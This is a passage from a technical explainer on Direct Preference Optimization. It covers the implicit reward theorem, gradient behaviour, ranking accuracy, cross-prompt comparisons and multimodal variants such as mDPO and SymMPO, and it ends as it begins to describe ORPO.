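Rafailov and colleagues show that cancelling Z(x) loses no useful information about the score. They call two scoring functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x). Equivalent functions form a class, and all functions in a class imply the same preferences because f(x) cancels from each difference. They also have the same optimal policy, because adding f(x) multiplies every exp(r/β) by exp(f(x)/β), which multiplies Z(x) by the same amount and leaves π* unchanged. In the example, scores of 10, 10.693 and 11.386 would lead to the same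 probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25.

Their Theorem 1 states that if β is positive and the reference policy gives every response positive probability, every such class contains a function of the form β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] for some policy π. The proof takes any scoring function r in the class and subtracts β log Z(x). The result stays in the class because Z(x) depends only on the prompt, and it equals β log(π*/π_ref) by the formula for the score. In the example, subtracting 0.470 gives −0.470, 0.223 and 0.916.

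Each class has only one function of this form. Suppose the implicit rewards of two policies π and π′ were in the same class. They would differ by some f(x), so π′(y | x) would equal π(y | x) exp(f(x)/β) for every response y. Each policy's probabilities sum to 1 over all responses, so exp(f(x)/β) must be 1. Therefore f(x) is zero and the policies are the same.

The theorem explains the subtitle of the DPO paper, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. Some policy can express any preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward model can, and that policy is already optimal for its own implicit reward. The theorem still relies on the tabular assumption, however, because the policy could be any conceivable distribution. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO recovers the RLHF policy if the true score is among the implicit rewards that the network can produce, a condition they consider untypical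 of language models.

Rafailov and colleagues also use the constant β log Z(x) to explain why PPO can be unstable. Subtracting it from the reward does not change which policy is best, but without a baseline like this, the gradient estimates can vary widely between samples. Developers who use PPO therefore train a second network to estimate a baseline, or subtract the reward of a human-written answer. The implicit reward already excludes β log Z(x).

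### A second route, from the way the pairs arose

The derivation so far depends on choosing a KL penalty, since a different penalty would give a different score. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, start from the data instead and ask when β log(π/π_ref) is the only score that leads to a desired target policy. They assume that each winner comes from the reference policy and each loser, independently, from some other distribution π_l. The label therefore records which distribution a response came from, not a judge's comparison of the two responses. The assumption about winners is roughly true whenever developers have first fine-tuned the reference policy on the winning responses.

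Pairs collected like this follow a Bradley–Terry model whose score is a density ratio, as Pukdee and colleagues found, and here the ratio is π_ref/π_l. The main condition concerns its shape. For a target policy π*, which no longer has to come from a reward, and with the prompt left out of the notation,

π_ref(y)/π_l(y) is proportional to [π*(y)/π_ref(y)]^β

The ratio of the reference policy's probabilities to the loser distribution's must be proportional to a power of the ratio of the target's probabilities to the reference policy's. Taking logarithms shows that the score behind the data is β log(π*/π_ref) plus a constant. If the data are plentiful and cover all responses, fitting β log(π/π_ref) to them makes π equal to π*. Won and colleagues prove that this is the only formula for the score that does so, up to an added constant.

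Without the reference policy, the score would be β log π, and the fit would make π proportional to π*/π_ref. In the three-response example, that gives about 5%, 19% and 76% instead of the target 25%, 50% and 25%. Won and colleagues call this normalised ratio the differential information distribution. They interpret it as the distribution of texts that have some property, such as being safe, where updating the reference policy on that property gives the target policy.

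The formula is unique only among those that work for every possible target. Someone who already knew the target could write other scores that are correct for that one case. If developers train with an exponent β that differs from the one in the data, the policy moves from the reference in the right pattern but too far or not far enough.

How demanding is the condition on the losers? Solving it for π_l gives

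π_l(y) proportional to π_ref(y) [π_ref(y)/π*(y)]^β

In the example, the losers would have to be A 79.0% of the time, B 19.8% and C 1.2%. Sampling them in these proportions requires knowing the target policy, which is what training is meant to find, and Won and colleagues list this as a limitation. If the target is not fixed in advance, the condition rules out almost nothing, because any loser distribution that gives every response positive probability satisfies it for some target, namely the one proportional to π_ref (π_ref/π_l)^(1/β). If the losers in the example came uniformly from A, B and C, DPO's target would be 88.9% A, 11.1% B and 0.02% C, so the response with the highest score would almost never appear. The theorem therefore identifies the policy that DPO reaches from such data, but does not show that the policy is desirable.

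Won and colleagues try to make the condition more plausible by proving it equivalent to an ordering in which the target favours winners over losers much more than the reference policy does, and the reference policy does so much more than π_l. Their proof seems to me to fail because it treats two sets of scores as nearly the same whenever both predict the recorded choices with near certainty. Margins of 10 and 20 both give the winner a probability above 99.99%, but the ratios behind them differ enormously.

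A synthetic test used a random reference policy over a set of classes, a target that was a sharper or flatter version of it, and losers constructed so that the condition held with β = 1. DPO's loss came closer to the target than the losses of ORPO, SLiC and two other methods. Because the data were constructed to meet the condition, the test checks the algebra but provides no evidence about real preferences.

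Won and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B on two public preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Magpie-Pro, with four values of β. A separate reward model scored the policies trained with β log(π/π_ref) higher than those trained with β log π. They conclude that real preferences are better described as encoding the change from the reference policy to the target policy than as encoding the target itself. The result fits that conclusion, but it would also follow if the reference policy only kept the model from drifting into bad text.

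In *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, Kim, Bae and colleagues treat DPO as one way to estimate the target distribution's probability ratios. These ratios determine the target completely, so the method needs neither a reward model nor a partition function.

### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO in 2023 on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The first task checked the derivation most directly because its true reward was known. GPT-2-large was given the first two to eight tokens of an IMDb film review and had to continue it as a positive review, with a sentiment classifier supplying the reward. The model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, giving six pairs per opening, and the more positive continuation in each pair was always labelled as preferred. Across 22 training runs with different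 methods and settings, the researchers recorded the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference policy every 100 steps.

DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence. It even outperformed a version of PPO that used the classifier's own scores instead of a learned reward. In theory the two methods share an optimum, so the gap must come from how closely each run approached it, and is therefore evidence about PPO's difficulties in practice. The judge in this test also always picked the more positive review, whereas a Bradley–Terry judge would sometimes pick the less positive one.

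The second task was to summarise Reddit posts. The researchers started from a fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and used human preferences that another team had collected on a similar model's summaries. GPT-4 compared the new summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57% at a sampling temperature of 0, which means the model always writes the most probable next token. At higher temperatures, PPO's win rate fell much more than DPO's. Fine-tuning on the winning summaries alone hardly improved on the starting model.

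Because GPT-4 was the judge, the researchers also asked people to compare summaries from DPO, sampled at a temperature of 0.25, with PPO's best. People preferred DPO's 58% of the time. With 272 responses, the 95% interval runs from about 52% to 64% if the responses were independent, so the advantage was real but may have been small. When GPT-4 judged the same comparison, DPO won 54% of the time if the prompt asked for a concise summary, but only 47% if it did not, which would have put PPO ahead. The researchers used the first prompt for their main results because its verdicts agreed better with people's.

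They also applied the same policies, without further training, to news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. With summaries sampled at a temperature of 0, GPT-4 rated DPO's better than the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26% of the time. Both rates were well below those on Reddit posts, where DPO had also done better than PPO.

The third task, dialogue, used 170,000 conversations from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, each ending in a pair of responses. No suitable fine-tuned model existed, so the researchers made a reference policy by training Pythia-2.8B on the preferred responses. They used GPT-4 to compare each method's output with the preferred response in the test set. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on those responses. It matched or beat sampling 128 responses and keeping the one that a reward model scores highest, which takes far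 more computation.

The dialogue test provides little evidence about how DPO compares with PPO. The researchers tried a publicly available model trained with PPO on the same data, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia model, so they used the best of 128 samples as a rough stand-in for PPO.

Developers took a few months to adopt DPO. According to Lambert, they first had to find suitable data and discover that DPO needs surprisingly low learning rates. Zephyr-β, released in October 2023, was the first popular model trained with it. Tülu 2, Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B were later trained with DPO or one of its variants.

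## What the DPO loss asks of the policy's odds

The DPO margin contains four log-probabilities, one for each response under the policy and one for each under the reference policy. The derivation grouped them by response, as a difference between two implicit rewards. Grouping them by model gives the same number in another form:

margin = β log{[π(y_w | x)/π(y_l | x)] / [π_ref(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)]}

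The numerator is the policy's pair odds and the denominator is the reference policy's, so the margin is β times the log of an odds ratio. Medical researchers compute an odds ratio when they divide the odds of recovery among treated patients by the odds among untreated ones. Here the treatment is training, and the outcome is which of the two responses a model wrote, given that it wrote one of them.

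Many related losses start from the policy's pair odds but compare them with different quantities. *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal, 2024) shows this by writing the losses in one notation. DPO compares the policy's pair odds with those of the reference policy, whereas ORPO uses the policy's own probabilities of not generating each response.

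### Three probabilities for one pair

In the example pair from the first section, the policy's log-odds were 1.6 in the winner's favour. Suppose the reference policy's were 0.6. The log-odds ratio is then 1.0, and with β = 0.1 the margin is 0.1. DPO's predicted preference probability, its estimate of how often the judge picks the winner, is σ(0.1), or 52.5%. This differs from the 83% chance that the policy wrote the winner, given that it wrote one of the two, and from the 2 × 10⁻⁴¹ chance that it generates the winner at all.

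The DPO loss compares only the two responses in the pair. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) makes this explicit by deriving it as a ranking loss for a group of two responses. If the policy shifted probability from both responses to a third without changing the ratio between their probabilities, the loss would stay the same.

At the start of training, the policy usually equals the reference policy. Every margin is then 0, every prediction is 50%, and the loss is 0.693 on every pair, even when the policy gives one response a million times the probability of the other.

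### How far the odds have to move

The logistic loss is smallest where the margin equals the judge's log-odds of preferring the winner, log[η/(1 − η)]. Setting the DPO margin equal to this, dividing by β and exponentiating gives the target for the policy's pair odds:

π(y_w | x)/π(y_l | x) = [π_ref(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] × [η/(1 − η)]^(1/β)

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) prove that, with a Bradley–Terry judge and a sufficiently flexible policy, both DPO and RLHF multiply the reference policy's pair odds by a factor that depends only on the judge and β.

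| Preference probability η | Factor at β = 1 | Factor at β = 0.5 | Factor at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.22 | 1.49 | 7.4 |
| 75% | 3 | 9 | 59,049 |
| 90% | 9 | 81 | 3.5 billion |

The policy's log-odds must therefore change by 1/β units for each unit of the judge's log-odds. At β = 0.1, if the judge picks the winner three times out of four, the policy's odds must change by a factor of 3¹⁰.

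A 59,049-fold increase in the odds for a mild preference is a modest change per token when the responses are long. The natural logarithm of 59,049 is about 11. If two responses have 420 tokens each, and the winner's log-probability rises by 5.5 while the loser's falls by 5.5, a typical token probability of 0.8 becomes 0.81 in the winner and 0.79 in the loser. Short responses need larger changes per token. A winner of 20 tokens at 0.8 each has a log-probability of −4.5, so it could gain at most 4.5, even if the policy became certain to write it. The rest of the 11 would have to come from lowering the loser's log-probability.

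Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for the Reddit summaries. In the film review experiment they tried values from 0.05 to 5, for which a 75% preference implies multiplying the reference model's odds by factors from 3.5 billion down to 1.25. They report that they barely tuned β for summaries, even though these targets differ so much. One likely reason is that developers stop training long before the policy reaches the target, so β matters largely through its effect on the gradient.

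### The gradient

The derivative of the logistic loss with respect to the margin is −σ(−margin). The reference policy is frozen, so only the policy's two log-probabilities change with the parameters, and the chain rule gives the gradient for one pair:

−β σ(−margin) [∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)]

Training steps go against the gradient, so they push the winner's log-probability up and the loser's down. The reference policy affects the weight σ(−margin) but not the direction of the bracket. (The derivation in the appendix of the DPO paper prints the weight with the winner and loser swapped, which would put the most effort into pairs that are already right. The formula in the main text is correct.)

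At β = 0.1, if the policy's log-odds on a pair have risen by 20 since the start of training, the margin is 2 and the weight is 0.12. If they have fallen by 20, the margin is −2 and the weight is 0.88. The implicit reward ranks the second pair wrongly, and that pair gets a push about seven times as strong.

How soon the weight fades depends on β. It starts at 0.5 and drops to 0.25 when the margin reaches 1.10. At β = 5 this happens once the pair odds have grown by 25%, but at β = 0.1 they must grow 59,049-fold. A small β therefore keeps the weight near 0.5 over a much larger change in the odds. It also shrinks the whole gradient, but optimisers such as RMSprop, which Rafailov and colleagues used, reduce this effect by rescaling their steps to the typical size of recent gradients.

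Rafailov and colleagues also tried an unweighted loss that raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's. On Reddit posts, the resulting model wrote "when" dozens of times in a row. A log-probability has no lower limit, so without DPO's shrinking weight the loss can keep falling as long as the losers become less probable.

If the judge picks a response with probability η and sometimes picks the other, the pushes on the policy's odds partly cancel. The average push is β[η − σ(margin)], which becomes negative and lowers the odds once the margin exceeds the judge's log-odds. Similarly, *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a DPO step makes an individual response more probable when its true chance of winning exceeds the chance implied by the current policy.

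### When the loser stays more probable

A positive margin means that the policy's pair odds are higher than the reference policy's, though not necessarily above 1. The table gives four cases at β = 1.

| Reference policy's log-odds | Policy's log-odds | Margin | Weight | More probable under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −3 | 0 | 0.50 | Loser, 20 to 1 |
| −3 | −1 | 2 | 0.12 | Loser, 2.7 to 1 |
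| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 | Winner, 20 to 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 0.88 | Winner, 2.7 to 1 |

In the second row, DPO counts the pair as correct and makes only a small update, although the policy still gives the loser a higher probability than the winner. The reverse happens in the fourth row, where the policy gives the winner a higher probability but DPO counts the pair as wrong and makes a large update. Wills and colleagues call the share of pairs whose margin has the right sign "contextual preference accuracy", and warn that a high value does not show that the policy's own responses have improved.

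The second row comes from *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which calls the problem premature satisfaction. How serious it is depends on β and on the reference policy's error. At β = 0.1, the weight in that row would be 0.45, hardly less than at the start. But if the reference policy's log-odds were −50, as they can be for long responses, the weight at the same β would fall to 0.007 by the time the policy reached even odds.

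Even perfect training can leave the loser more probable than the winner, as in the three-response example. The target formula implies that this happens whenever the reference policy favoured the loser by more than the factor in the earlier table, a condition that Yang and colleagues also derive. For a 75% preference and β = 0.1, the reference policy would have to favour the loser by more than 59,049 to 1. A difference in length alone can produce such a ratio. If every token has a probability of 0.8 under the reference policy, a winner 50 tokens longer than the loser is about 70,000 times less probable before training.

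Under the condition that Yang and colleagues set, the target odds lie between the reference policy's odds and even odds, so a perfect optimiser with unlimited judgments of the pair would also stop in that region. The KL penalty therefore keeps policies there, rather than the weak gradients that Yang and colleagues describe as trapping them.

Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, treat the reference policy's log-odds as a threshold for the policy's log-odds. DPO updates the policy strongly below this threshold and weakly above it, whether or not the policy ranks the pair correctly. They call the weak updates on misranked pairs underfitting and the strong updates on correctly ranked pairs overfitting. The second label seems unfair if the aim is to match RLHF, because RLHF's target policy multiplies the reference policy's odds by the same factor whether or not those odds already favoured the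 winner.

As a simple remedy, Yuan and colleagues propose HyPO, a variant of DPO that replaces the reference policy's log-odds with zero whenever they favour the loser. In the second row of the table, this changes the margin from 2 to −1 and the weight from 0.12 to 0.73. They report that HyPO achieves an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on tests of general instruction following.

The change has a theoretical drawback, because σ(margin) is no longer a preference probability. For the pair in the second row, HyPO assigns 27% to the recorded choice, and it would have assigned 12% to the other response if the judge had chosen that one. The two add up to 39% instead of 100%, so the loss is no longer the negative log-likelihood of any model of the judge, and the derivation of the RLHF optimum no longer applies.

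### Ranking accuracy in trained models

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the winner at least as much probability as the loser. Chen and colleagues distinguish it from reward accuracy, the share in which the winner has the higher implicit reward. Some evaluations mix the two. *AgenticGen* (2026), which describes a system for generating video advertisements, reports that DPO raised average preference accuracy from 50.2% to 57.4%, but the first figure uses the probability of the response and the second uses the implicit reward. The rise therefore does not measure a change in either accuracy. The implicit reward could not have supplied a baseline, because a policy compared with itself has a margin of 0 on every pair.

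In 2024, Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy for more than a dozen open models on six preference datasets, using 1,000 random examples from each. The table shows results for four models trained on preferences and tested on AlpacaFarm, a dataset with several human votes per pair. The last column gives the accuracy that perfect training would achieve, estimated by applying the target formula to those votes with β from 0.01 to 10.

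| Model | Accuracy, length-normalised | Accuracy, whole-response probability | Estimated ideal for whole responses (lowest / median / highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% | 42% | 90% / 99% / 100% |
| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 53% | 42% | 91% / 99% / 100% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 40% | 67% / 93% / 100% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 40% | 91% / 99% / 100% |

Accuracy on whole responses is below 50% partly because preferred responses tend to be longer, which makes them less probable. Dividing the log-probability by length removes most of this effect, but a model does not sample from length-normalised probabilities.

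The estimated ideals look too high. Chen and colleagues treated a unanimous vote by four raters as a 99.9% preference, but if each rater had a 75% chance of picking the winner, all four would do so 32% of the time. The implied rise in accuracy from about 42% to 90% is also hard to believe. At β = 10, a 99.9% preference only doubles the pair odds, so nearly half of all pairs would need reference odds between 1/2 and 1, yet the log-probabilities of whole responses commonly differ by ten or more.

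Comparing models before and after DPO gives better evidence. On the same dataset, Zephyr's accuracy on whole responses was 41.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 42.1% after DPO, and Tülu 2's rose from 41.9% to 42.1%. The length-normalised figures changed just as little. Judges liked both models more after DPO, so DPO must have achieved this without reordering many of these pairs.

Chen and colleagues then trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, with three random seeds each, and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs throughout training. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, the loss fell steadily, but at the point of lowest validation loss the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly. Most of the progress came from larger margins on pairs that were already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved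 substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

They explain this with a threshold for the loss. If the reference policy's log-odds favour the loser by c, the policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when its loss is at most −log σ(βc), the loss when the policy gives the two responses even odds. At β = 0.1, the loss has to fall from 0.693 to 0.313 if c = 10, and to 0.007 if c = 50. If the reference policy favours the winner by 10 instead, the loss can rise to 1.313 before the ranking becomes wrong. The pairs with the largest c were also much longer than the easy ones, as one would expect because log-odds are computed from sums over tokens.

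These experiments used small models that are now several years old, and the training runs used a single dataset. Yuan and colleagues note, citing other work, that after DPO the implicit reward and the probability rank responses in the same order only about 50% of the time. They also tested three versions of Llama 3 8B as reference policies on UltraFeedback and found that a better reference policy gives only limited help. Even the best version, which had already had preference training, ranked the loser higher in about 45% of pairs.

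Low ranking accuracy does not show that DPO has failed, because people judge a model by what it writes. Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with win rate, the share of a model's responses that a GPT-4 judge preferred to the reference policy's. Early in the training of Pythia 2.8B, both rose. Later, ranking accuracy and test loss kept improving while win rate fell. They also trained versions with the reference policy's log-odds multiplied by a number between 0 and 2. Multipliers of 1.25 or more kept the policy closer to the reference, and in those versions ranking accuracy and win rate moved together. They tentatively suggest that pushing the margins too far damages the writing ability the model acquired in its original training.

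## Why both responses must answer the same prompt

Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, β log Z(x) cancels from the DPO margin, and so does any other term that depends only on the prompt. For example, if a judge is lenient on a prompt and scores both responses two points higher, the winner still leads by the same amount.

The probability of the prompt itself also cancels. A language model can give the prompt a probability π(x), so the joint probability of prompt and response is π(x) × π(y | x). Using joint probabilities in the DPO loss adds β log[π(x)/π_ref(x)] to both implicit rewards, which leaves the margin and its gradient unchanged. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (Bansal, Suvarna et al., 2024) proves this as a lemma.

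With only one response per prompt, there is no second reward to subtract, so the log Z(x) term does not cancel. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) points out that a method trained on single rated responses therefore has to learn this term explicitly.

### Responses to different prompts

Suppose y₁ answers prompt x₁ and y₂ answers prompt x₂. Writing each score in terms of its optimal policy, as in the derivation of DPO, gives

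r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂) = β log[π*(y₁ | x₁)/π_ref(y₁ | x₁)] − β log[π*(y₂ | x₂)/π_ref(y₂ | x₂)] + β[log Z(x₁) − log Z(x₂)]

The last term remains, and it can be large enough to reverse a ranking. Let x₁ be the prompt from the earlier example, with responses A, B and C and β = 0.5. Let x₂ be a prompt with two possible responses, D and E, each with a reference probability of 0.5. D has a score of 1.386 and E has a score of 2.079, so Z(x₂) = 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 64 = 40.

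| Prompt | Response | Score | β log Z | Implicit reward under π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | A | 0 | 0.470 | −0.470 |
| x₁ | B | 0.693 | 0.470 | 0.223 |
| x₁ | C | 1.386 | 0.470 | 0.916 |
| x₂ | D | 1.386 | 1.844 | −0.458 |
| x₂ | E | 2.079 | 1.844 | 0.235 |

D scores 0.693 higher than B, so a Bradley–Terry judge would prefer D two-thirds of the time. But D's implicit reward is 0.681 lower than B's, which gives a predicted probability of only 34%. The two reward differences are 1.374 apart because β log Z differs by that amount between the two prompts.

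An implicit reward measures a response against what the reference policy would write for the same prompt. D is the worse of two good responses to x₂, while B is better than the response the reference policy writes most often for x₁. Training on "D beats B" without the leftover term would therefore harm even an already optimal policy. It would raise D's probability and, because the probabilities for x₂ must sum to 1, lower the probability of E, the better response.

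### Judges who compare across prompts

Bansal and colleagues showed judges two different prompts with one response each and asked which response better answered its own prompt. The prompts were Reddit posts to summarise or requests from Anthropic's helpfulness data. ChatGPT made most of the judgments, and people made 2,000 across the same-prompt and cross-prompt tasks. Human agreement on summaries was 62% when the prompts differed and 69% when they were the same. On the helpfulness data, the figures were 69% and 70%.

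In one example, someone asks why a dog without fleas keeps scratching, and a response that suggests dry skin and a bath loses to one that recommends a vet. Someone else asks for a chili recipe, and a response that claims to know nothing about cooking loses to one that asks what kind of chili they want. Ordinary preference data don't distinguish between the two losing responses, but a person who compared them preferred the one about the dog. When judges compared two responses that had both won or both lost their original pairs, they picked one over the other 71% of the time.

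When judges compared a response that had won its original pair with one that had lost its own, they failed to prefer the original winner 48% of the time. Bansal and colleagues conclude that preferences depend on the context of the comparison. That may be true, but fixed scores would also produce this result, because the loser of a strong pair can be better than the winner of a weak one, as D is better than B.

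Their loss, joint preference optimisation (JPO), is the DPO loss with joint probabilities. When the prompts differ, the prompt probabilities no longer cancel, and the margin gains

β log[π(x₁)/π_ref(x₁)] − β log[π(x₂)/π_ref(x₂)]

The paper calls this a correction factor and does not discuss log Z. In principle, though, the factor can supply exactly the missing term. Imagine a policy that writes the prompt as well as the response, with a KL penalty on the joint distribution. The earlier algebra then gives

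π*(x, y) = π_ref(x, y) exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z

where Z is now one constant for all prompts, so it cancels from every comparison. Summing over responses gives π*(x) = π_ref(x) Z(x)/Z. The correction factor at the optimum is therefore β[log Z(x₁) − log Z(x₂)], and the response probabilities for each prompt are still those of the RLHF optimum. In the example, the model would have to make x₂ about 16 times more probable relative to x₁ than it was under the reference policy. This works only if the training code counts the prompt's tokens, which DPO code normally leaves out, and if the model actually learns the new prompt probabilities.

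Bansal and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with JPO on both kinds of comparison and had ChatGPT compare the model's responses with those in the datasets. JPO won 72.9% of the time on summaries and 75.0% on the helpfulness data, against 67.7% and 71.7% for DPO. JPO had roughly twice as many comparisons as DPO, but it still won 71.9% of the time on summaries when given the same number. KTO, which needs no pairs, reached 71.4% on summaries but only 71.5% on the helpfulness data. Comparing across prompts may therefore contribute little to JPO's advantage on summaries, although the same argument is weaker for the helpfulness data.

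*Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) also contrasts responses to different prompts, but no judge compares them. It pairs winners with losers from across a batch of related prompts and weights each pair by how similar the prompts are. The loss, which *Diffusion-RPO* (2024) writes out in full, has no log Z term. Similar prompts may well have similar values of Z, but this isn't guaranteed. Also, a response that beats another response to the same prompt would not necessarily beat a response to a different prompt.

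### Cross-prompt comparisons for reward models

A separate reward model doesn't have this problem, because its scores need not correspond to probabilities that sum to 1. It can raise every score for x₂ without lowering any of them. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that cross-prompt comparisons can be better training data. Two responses sampled from one model for the same prompt are often about equally good, which makes the judge's choice close to random. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more, so the judge makes fewer mistakes. They prove this for the case where each prompt's scores have a symmetric, single-peaked distribution around their average, and the judge's accuracy rises with the gap between scores, but more slowly as the gap grows.

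They tested this with judges simulated by adding noise to the scores of an existing reward model. New reward models trained on 40,000 comparisons then picked the best of 500 responses to each test prompt. The models trained on cross-prompt comparisons picked better responses than those trained on same-prompt comparisons. The gain was largest when the same-prompt pairs consisted of the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, and mostly vanished when they consisted of the best and the worst.

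The simulation leaves out a difficulty that human judges would face, because they have no reward scores to consult. Bansal and colleagues doubt that people could sensibly compare a response about cooking fried rice with one about stealing a neighbour's wifi. Reward scores may not be comparable across prompts either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, notes that the Bradley–Terry likelihood depends only on reward differences between responses to the same prompt. A reward model trained in the usual way can therefore add an arbitrary offset to all the scores for a prompt, and a simulated judge based on it would treat that offset as a real difference in quality.

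Some of the extra accuracy also comes from learning which prompts get better responses on average. That information does not help choose between responses to the same prompt, and adding it to the scores would not change the optimal policy.

### Lowering the loss without using the prompt

A term that depends only on the prompt cancels from the margin, but a term h(y) that depends only on the response adds h(y_w) − h(y_l) to it. If the more polite response wins 80% of the pairs in a dataset, a model that scores politeness alone can reduce the average logistic loss from 0.693 to 0.500. The loss can therefore fall without the model learning anything about how well the response fits the prompt, even though π(y | x) is conditional on the prompt.

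Models that take both images and text provide the clearest test, because researchers can remove the image and keep the rest of the prompt. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 preference pairs about images, then repeated the training with every image removed. On MMHalBench, which tests whether answers are true to a picture, the model trained without images did about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better, so training on the pairs had made little use of what the images showed.

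*Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) describes the same risk for models that read microscope slides of tissue. Even when both answers concern the same slide, the question alone can make one of them more likely, so the DPO loss can fall without the model using the slide.

### Changing the image and keeping the response

The remedy in *mDPO* is a second loss that holds the response fixed and changes the image. With m_w as the original image and m_l as a degraded version, the margin is

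β log[π(y_w | m_w, x)/π_ref(y_w | m_w, x)] − β log[π(y_w | m_l, x)/π_ref(y_w | m_l, x)]

Now h(y_w) appears in both terms and cancels, so the model can lower this loss only by using the image. The full method, also called mDPO, adds this loss to the ordinary DPO loss, along with an anchor term that discourages decreases in the winner's probability.

| Model | Training | MMHalBench score (0 to 6) | Descriptions that mention absent objects | Share of real objects mentioned |
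|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny 3B | Before | 2.11 | 43.0% | 75.6% |
| | DPO | 2.28 | 44.3% | 74.1% |
| | mDPO | 2.96 | 27.0% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA 7B | Before | 2.19 | 54.7% | 51.8% |
| | DPO | 2.14 | 49.0% | 55.1% |
| | mDPO | 2.39 | 35.7% | 52.4% |

The last two columns come from separate benchmarks, Object HalBench and AMBER. Bunny mentioned fewer real objects after mDPO, so some of its improvement may come from mentioning less overall. That can't explain why its score on questions with a false premise about the picture rose from 1.50 with DPO to 4.17 with mDPO, although the category has only a dozen questions. Bunny's overall score fell from 2.96 to 2.36 without the image loss and to 2.50 without the anchor.

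Wang and colleagues got the best results when they made the degraded image by cropping out a piece smaller than 20% of the original. When they used an unrelated image instead, 40.7% of Bunny's descriptions mentioned absent objects, probably because unrelated images are too easy to tell apart from the original.

Changing the image brings back the leftover term, because Z depends on the condition, which now includes the image. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that the margin should include c = β log Z(m_w, x) − β log Z(m_l, x). Leaving c out changes the weight of a pair's gradient but not its direction. If the margin without c is 0 and c is 1.374, as in the earlier example, the weight should be 0.20 instead of 0.50. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) makes the same objection,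 calling the missing term an uncontrollable offset that shifts the decision boundary for each training example.

Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by using two similar images, m and m′, each with its own correct response, y and y′. Their method, SymMPO, trains the model to prefer y to y′ given m, and y′ to y given m′. Each comparison has a single image, so log Z cancels. The design also prevents the shortcut. If training changed the policy in the same way for both images, the margins would be a and −a, and the two losses would add up to

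log(1 + e^(−a)) + log(1 + e^a)

The model cannot lower the combined loss below 1.386, its value at the start of training, without using the images. The same construction would work for text. For example, the goldfish poem that begins every sentence with "g" could be the preferred response under its original prompt and the rejected one under a prompt that forbids the letter.

In tests on LLaVA 7B with the same source images and prompts, SymMPO scored 2.89 on MMHalBench, compared with 2.71 for mDPO and 2.44 for DPO. But on Object HalBench, 19.5% of SymMPO's descriptions mentioned absent objects, about the same as mDPO's 19.9% and well above DPO's 12.9%. Liu and colleagues suspect the cause is the captions used to build their training pairs, which missed fine visual detail. SymMPO also uses extra responses and penalizes unequal margins, which mDPO does not, so the comparison does not show how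 much the missing log Z term matters.

Work from 2026 uses both designs. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still trains with mDPO's three losses and small random crops. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* proposes Pair-DPO for tissue slides, which are too large to edit faithfully. Pair-DPO adds a second real slide with the opposite verified finding. *MCPO* (2026), a method for shortening a model's written reasoning about images, adds a term computed without the image. This term is meant to make the preferred reasoning gain probability faster with the image than without it.

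*PEA-DPO* (2026) measures the image's contribution as the log of the ratio between a response's probability with the image and its probability without it. Subtracting the loser's value from the winner's gives the part of the policy's log-odds that comes from the image. The rest is the policy's preference from the text alone, and ordinary DPO can increase either part. The paper also distinguishes insensitivity across images from insensitivity within one image, where the model cannot reliably produce the correct response even with the right image. A loss that only compares images may not fix the second problem, because the correct response can be more probable with the right image than with the wrong one and still be less probable than an incorrect response.

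## Odds-ratio losses that need no reference model

DPO scores a pair by how far the policy's odds have moved from those of a frozen reference policy, so a pair can count as correct even when the policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability. Several later losses drop the reference policy and score each response by the policy's own probability of it. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) introduced one of these, odds ratio preference optimisation, which uses the standard definition of odds, p/(1 − p).

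Supervised fine-tuning of a small model, OPT-350M, on only the winning responses from HH-RLHF raised the log-probabilities of the losing responses as well. To correct this flaw, ORPO adds a mild penalty on the losing response to the ordinary fine-tuning loss, so that one stage of training covers both fine-tuning and preference learning.

### The loss

ORPO starts from the length-normalised probability, which for a response of T tokens is

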